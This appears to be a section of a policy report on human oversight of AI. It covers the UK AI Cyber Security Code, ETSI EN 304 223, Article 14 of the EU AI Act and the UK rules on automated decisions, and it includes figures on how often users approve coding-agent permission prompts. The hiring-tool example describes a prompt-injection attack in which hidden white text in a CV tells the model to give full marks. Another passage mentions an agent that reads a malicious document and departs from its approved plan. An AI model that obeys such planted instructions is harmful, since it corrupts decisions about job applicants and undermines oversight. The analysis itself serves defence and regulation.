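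So the defenders are right that people can review AI well, and Green's pessimism about human ability was too general. His demand for evidence is better founded, because results vary so much between jobs that a company can't infer from a sensible design or someone else's trial that its own reviewers reduce risk.

### Checklists and experiments

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to test human oversight. It is about the EU's AI Act, but the same problem arises under 4.3. One way is a checklist. An auditor asks whether reviewers have been trained and told about automation bias, and whether the system has a stop button. This is quick and cheap, but a company can pass with reviewers who miss most errors. The Pakistani physicians, for example, would have met the training requirement.

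In an experiment, reviewers work with the system for a set period while researchers record which bad outputs they catch and whether their overrides are correct. This is the right thing to measure, but it requires people who know how to run such studies, and the results may not carry over from one job to another. Nobody has settled how often a company should repeat the experiment, for instance after each model update or change of staff.

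Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and running an experiment where it leaves doubt. But oversight that doesn't work can still clearly pass the checklist, and then no experiment would follow. Where errors have serious consequences, a company would do better to start with a small experiment on its own system. It could mix known errors into the reviewers' normal queue, block them from taking effect, and count how many the reviewers catch. A second person could check a sample of overrides for mistakes. Together these give rough values for *d* and *f*.

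The test needs enough planted errors to show whether review helps. If reviewers catch 30 of 50, the estimated catch rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 74%. That includes the 49% needed to break even in the earlier example, so the company still couldn't tell. Catching 120 of 200 narrows the interval to about 53% to 67%. The company should also set a pass mark beforehand. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, an organisation can defend almost any arrangement in hindsight as the best possible.

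### Approving an agent's actions

Human review is hardest with AI agents, which carry out long tasks by taking many actions on their own. If a person must approve each action, as in manual release, few people can keep up.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) has the most detailed figures. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. Users approved 97% of its permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless, because most commands are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them.

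Anthropic's experiment provides stronger evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, partway through, replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, in which an automated classifier replaces most of the prompts, blocked 89% of the same commands.

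Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and it gave no figure for how often auto mode blocked harmless commands in this test, so *f* is unknown. The testers had no code of their own at risk, so real developers are probably more careful, but they could catch three times as many dangerous commands as the testers and still miss most of them. If one command in a thousand is dangerous and each prompt takes five seconds, a developer with the testers' detection rate would spend about 14 hours on 10,000 prompts and stop one or two of the ten dangerous commands.

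Other research helps to explain why people approve so many agent actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents with agents and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions were approved automatically, a setting some users switch on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command without its effect on the user's files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver. A tool that treats a long run of approvals as a sign of trust could therefore start asking less often because its user is tired.

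Asking users fewer and better questions looks more promising. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes tools that seek approval for a whole plan, and others that let the agent act freely inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what it can reach. Anthropic reported that sandboxing cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%, but a sandbox protects the user only if it is configured correctly. Users also seem to pay more attention to plans than to commands. Anthropic found that they rejected 39% of plans and 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those users may have wanted a different approach, so the gap doesn't show that they are good at spotting danger. An approved plan also gives little protection if the agent later reads a malicious document and departs from the plan. A separate confirmation is still worth the interruption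 for actions that nobody can undo.

A System Operator that lists step-by-step approval as a risk control would struggle to verify that control under 4.3 with numbers like these. It could redesign the review, or replace it with a classifier and stop claiming human oversight as a control, in which case 4.3 would no longer apply. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026), a review of commercial agents, found that users may have little or no control over how such a classifier decides. Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026, but it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

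## The principle in ETSI's standard and beside the law on human oversight

DSIT always meant the Code to become an international standard. It took the text to ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, a non-profit body with over 900 member organisations that the EU recognises as one of its three official standards bodies. ETSI turned the Code and its guide into three documents during 2025:

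- TS 104 223, a technical specification with all thirteen principles, came out in April as ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025).
- TR 104 128, ETSI's version of the Implementation Guide, followed in May.
- EN 304 223, a revision of the April specification under the same title, became a European Standard on 8 December.

### What ETSI changed

Both versions of the standard keep the wording of Principle 4's five provisions and change only the numbering, so DSIT's 4.3 is now 5.1.4-3. It is still the only requirement among the five, and it applies only where human oversight is a risk control.

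ETSI did change the references that DSIT had listed under the principle. It dropped the Microsoft one and kept the other three. In April it classed those three as necessary for applying the standard, but in EN 304 223 it moved them to a list of optional reading. This was sensible, because one of them, the OWASP AI Exchange, is a website that its contributors keep revising, and a company cannot comply with requirements that are always changing.

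ETSI also removed the Code's definition of explainability, although 5.1.4-2 still gives explainable outputs as an example of good design. Neither the standard nor the Code defines human oversight. ETSI has a separate specification on the explicability of AI, TS 104 224, but doesn't refer to it in EN 304 223.

ETSI defines a System Operator more broadly than DSIT does, adding organisations responsible for a system's ongoing maintenance. A contractor that only maintains a company's chatbot could therefore share responsibility for the chatbot's oversight features. This makes the unclear "and/or" in 5.1.4-1 a little harder to apply.

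ETSI's *TR 104 128* (2025) keeps the four scenarios from Sotiropoulos's guide and nearly all of the measures described earlier. One sentence was garbled in editing and now credits SHAP and LIME, the techniques for explaining a fraud score, with an intervention "which grants individuals the right" not to face solely automated decisions. That right came from data protection law, not software, and the sentence probably once named the provision, Article 22 of the UK GDPR.

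### What European Standard status means

National standards bodies must implement every European Standard that ETSI adopts. For EN 304 223, they had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting national standard. Slovenia published its national edition in January. Buyers across Europe can now cite one document in their contracts, which helps companies that sell the same AI system in several countries.

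The status doesn't oblige any company to follow EN 304 223, and it doesn't give companies that do a presumption of compliance with the EU AI Act. Under Article 40 of the Act, that presumption comes only from harmonised standards whose references the European Commission has published in the EU's Official Journal, and only for the requirements those standards cover. The Commission asked two other bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the harmonised standards. ETSI lists the AI Act only as background reading and doesn't claim that its standard gives a presumption of compliance.

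The harmonised standards have been slow to arrive. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, was still waiting for them when it wrote its *Conformity assessment guideline*. Even if the Commission recognised EN 304 223, the benefit would most naturally fall under Article 15 of the Act, which covers cybersecurity. Article 14 covers human oversight and requires much more than Principle 4 does.

### Testing, updates and uptake

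For companies that want to prove they meet the standard, ETSI points to TS 104 216, a specification for assessing conformance. In January, techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026) described the specification as still in development, and ETSI does not appear to have published it since.

ETSI has yet to settle whether "verify" in provision 5.1.4-3 means testing only the equipment or the reviewers as well. Until it does, two companies can both claim conformance on very different evidence. Scott Cadzow, who chairs the ETSI committee behind the standard, said in the announcement from ETSI (2026) that organisations can have "full confidence" in AI systems that are secure by design, but that is premature for human oversight.

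The UK has been slow to update its own text. The UK government's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025), the web page that hosts the Code, promises that the Code and guide will be revised to mirror ETSI's versions. In January 2026 techUK expected this to happen soon, but on 19 May the page still showed no changes since it was first published. The delay makes little difference to Principle 4, whose provisions already match ETSI's. Copying ETSI's text exactly would make the Code slightly worse, because it would remove the Code's definition of explainability.

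Nobody seems to have measured how many organisations follow the Code. The closest evidence is the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), for which Ipsos questioned 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025. The survey didn't cover the AI Code, but it found that 22% of businesses had heard of a related voluntary code on software security and 16% had heard of one on cyber governance.

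The survey also found that 31% of businesses were using AI, adopting it or considering it. Of those, 24% had practices for managing AI's cyber security risks, or about 7% of all businesses. Some of them may follow Principle 4, but the survey doesn't show how many. Businesses that are aware of a code also may not have adopted it, and awareness of both related codes was far higher among large businesses (51%) than among the smallest.

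### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 applies to high-risk AI systems, which include safety components of regulated products and systems for certain listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring. It is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so it covers ordinary errors and discrimination as well as attacks. It is detailed enough that the Spanish agency AESIA wrote a whole guide to it, the *Human oversight guideline*.

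The people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely.

The Act divides responsibility for oversight more clearly than DSIT did. A provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The provider must build in oversight measures where technically feasible and identify any that the customer should put in place. The customer, which the Act calls a deployer, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. ETSI notes that its Developers can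 be providers and its System Operators can be deployers, so many companies will have duties under the Act that overlap with the voluntary provisions.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone them as part of a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

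### Automated decisions in UK law

In his guide, Sotiropoulos referred readers to Article 22 of the UK GDPR. That article gave people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision had legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions for contracts, legal authorisation and explicit consent. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025) has since replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, which came fully into force on 5 February 2026.

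Most organisations can now make such decisions automatically if they give people information about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, described this as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*). The rules remain stricter for sensitive information, such as data on health or ethnicity. To base a solely automated decision on it, an organisation generally needs either explicit consent or a contractual or legal ground combined with a substantial public interest.

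A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Parliament didn't define "meaningful", but it required organisations to consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone. Ministers can make regulations on which cases count as having meaningful human involvement. In its earlier guidance on AI, the ICO expected reviewers to have the authority and competence to go against a recommendation, and to weigh it up rather than apply it routinely.

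The same Act has a looser test for the intelligence services, whose decisions do not count as "entirely automated" if the process gives a person an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the result. An override button that nobody presses would probably satisfy that test, but it would not satisfy the one for ordinary organisations, because a person who could have intervened but didn't look has taken no part in the decision. So a company that chooses an override over manual release for a significant decision should assume it needs the four safeguards.

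The ICO published draft guidance on the new rules on 31 March 2026 and consulted on it until 29 May. Under the chapter ICO's *What is ADM*, the scope depends on whether the system makes a decision about a person, whether the decision is significant and whether it is solely automated. The ICO had reason to clarify the scope, since ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The ICO must also write a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which the law firm Burges Salmon expected before the end of the year (*Automated decision making*, 2026).

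| | Principle 4 and EN 304 223 | EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Developers and System Operators that choose to follow it | Providers and deployers | The organisation responsible for the decision |
| What triggers them | For the one "shall", reliance on human oversight as a risk control | A high-risk AI system | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement |
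| What the human must be able to do | Reduce the risk, by means the company chooses | Understand, interpret, override and stop the system | Intervene when the affected person asks |
| Who enforces them | Nobody, unless a contract requires compliance | National market surveillance authorities | The ICO |

### One hiring tool under all three

Suppose a retailer buys an AI tool from a software company and uses it to recruit for shops in Manchester and Dublin. The tool scores 5,000 applications and rejects the 4,000 with the lowest scores. Recruiters read the other 1,000.

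Principle 4 is about security, and the obvious attackers here are applicants. One could add invisible white text to a CV instructing the model to award full marks. If the retailer claims to follow the Code and relies on recruiters to catch this, 5.1.4-3 applies. The software company, the retailer or both must give recruiters technical help, such as a display of all the text the model received. Recruiters are well placed to use it because a successful attack puts the CV among the 1,000 they see.

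But the people the tool wrongly rejects are among the other 4,000, and nobody looks at those. Principle 4 gives the retailer little reason to look unless it suspects that someone has tampered with the tool.

UK data protection law helps the Manchester applicants more. Losing the chance of a job is normally a significant effect, and no human took part in the rejections, so the retailer must give these applicants the four safeguards. The stricter rules on sensitive data also apply if a CV mentions a disability and the tool uses that in its score.

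The retailer might try to avoid the safeguards by asking a manager to approve the rejections. If she reviews all 4,000 in a four-hour afternoon, she spends less than four seconds on each, and her review is hard to describe as meaningful. At five minutes each, the reviews would take about 333 hours. If the retailer keeps the automatic rejections and 2% of those applicants ask for a human, it has 80 applications to review, which takes under seven hours at the same pace.

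Most employers would choose the seven hours. That is lawful, but it helps only the applicants who ask, and many people won't challenge a rejection from a shop when they can apply to another one. If the retailer does review every decision properly, the safeguards in Article 22C no longer apply, even if the reviewer makes worse decisions than the tool. Discrimination law still protects the applicants, but they lose the right to have someone look at the decision again.

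The EU AI Act, which covers the Dublin applicants, lists tools that filter job applications as high-risk. Its exemption for systems that pose no significant risk doesn't cover this tool, because the tool profiles people. From December 2027, the software company will have to design the tool for effective oversight, and the retailer will have to choose competent recruiters, train them and give them authority to overrule it. Article 14 doesn't require anyone to read every application, but recruiters can hardly reverse a bad rejection they never see, so the retailer will need some way of showing them the rejected applications. The retailer must already comply with the EU GDPR, which also restricts solely automated decisions.

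A regular random sample of rejections would help under all three regimes. If recruiters reread 200 of the 4,000 without seeing the scores and found that 10 deserved an interview, that would suggest about 200 wrongful rejections, and the retailer could lower the threshold or fix the tool. A few test CVs with hidden instructions would check the defence against attackers at the same time. The ICO already expects employers to test for bias regularly and review it monthly, according to Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment*.

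### Whether the principle should be mandatory

The best argument for the voluntary approach is speed. ETSI published the principle as a specification within three months of the Code and as a European Standard within eleven. The EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024, but its oversight duties for hiring tools won't apply until about three and a half years later. AI systems change a lot in that time, and a standards body can revise a standard more easily than a parliament can amend a law.

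A voluntary standard can also spread through contracts. EN 304 223 requires companies that adopt it to carry out due diligence on external providers, and recommends that they ensure those providers follow it too. ETSI suggests asking cloud and model suppliers for evidence. If a few large banks did this, many suppliers would have to comply to keep the banks' business, whatever the law required. The approach also suits small organisations, because they can choose measures they can afford.

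But a supplier whose customers don't demand compliance can ignore all of this without penalty. Most respondents to the Call for Views supported DSIT's plan, but 11% opposed it, and BCS wanted a mandatory code. A voluntary code is a poor way to protect people rejected by a hiring tool, because they have no contract with its supplier and no way to insist that the employer follow a standard.

Binding law doesn't guarantee good oversight either. The ICO spoke with 30 employers about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026, when restrictions on automated decisions had been in force for years. It concluded that many employers who automate recruitment were "likely relying on solely automated decisions", as quoted in Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean*, and that they often didn't realise it. Thirty employers are a small group, but the finding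 shows that companies can overlook a legal duty as easily as a voluntary one. However, a regulator looked into how employers were using automated decisions and can now act on what it found, while no one has that job for the Code.

Making Principle 4 compulsory would achieve little by itself, because a company could still avoid its one requirement by not relying on human oversight. A useful law would have to specify when human review is necessary, who must provide it and how well it must work. Article 14 covers the first two. It also requires "effective" oversight but sets no minimum rate at which reviewers must catch errors.
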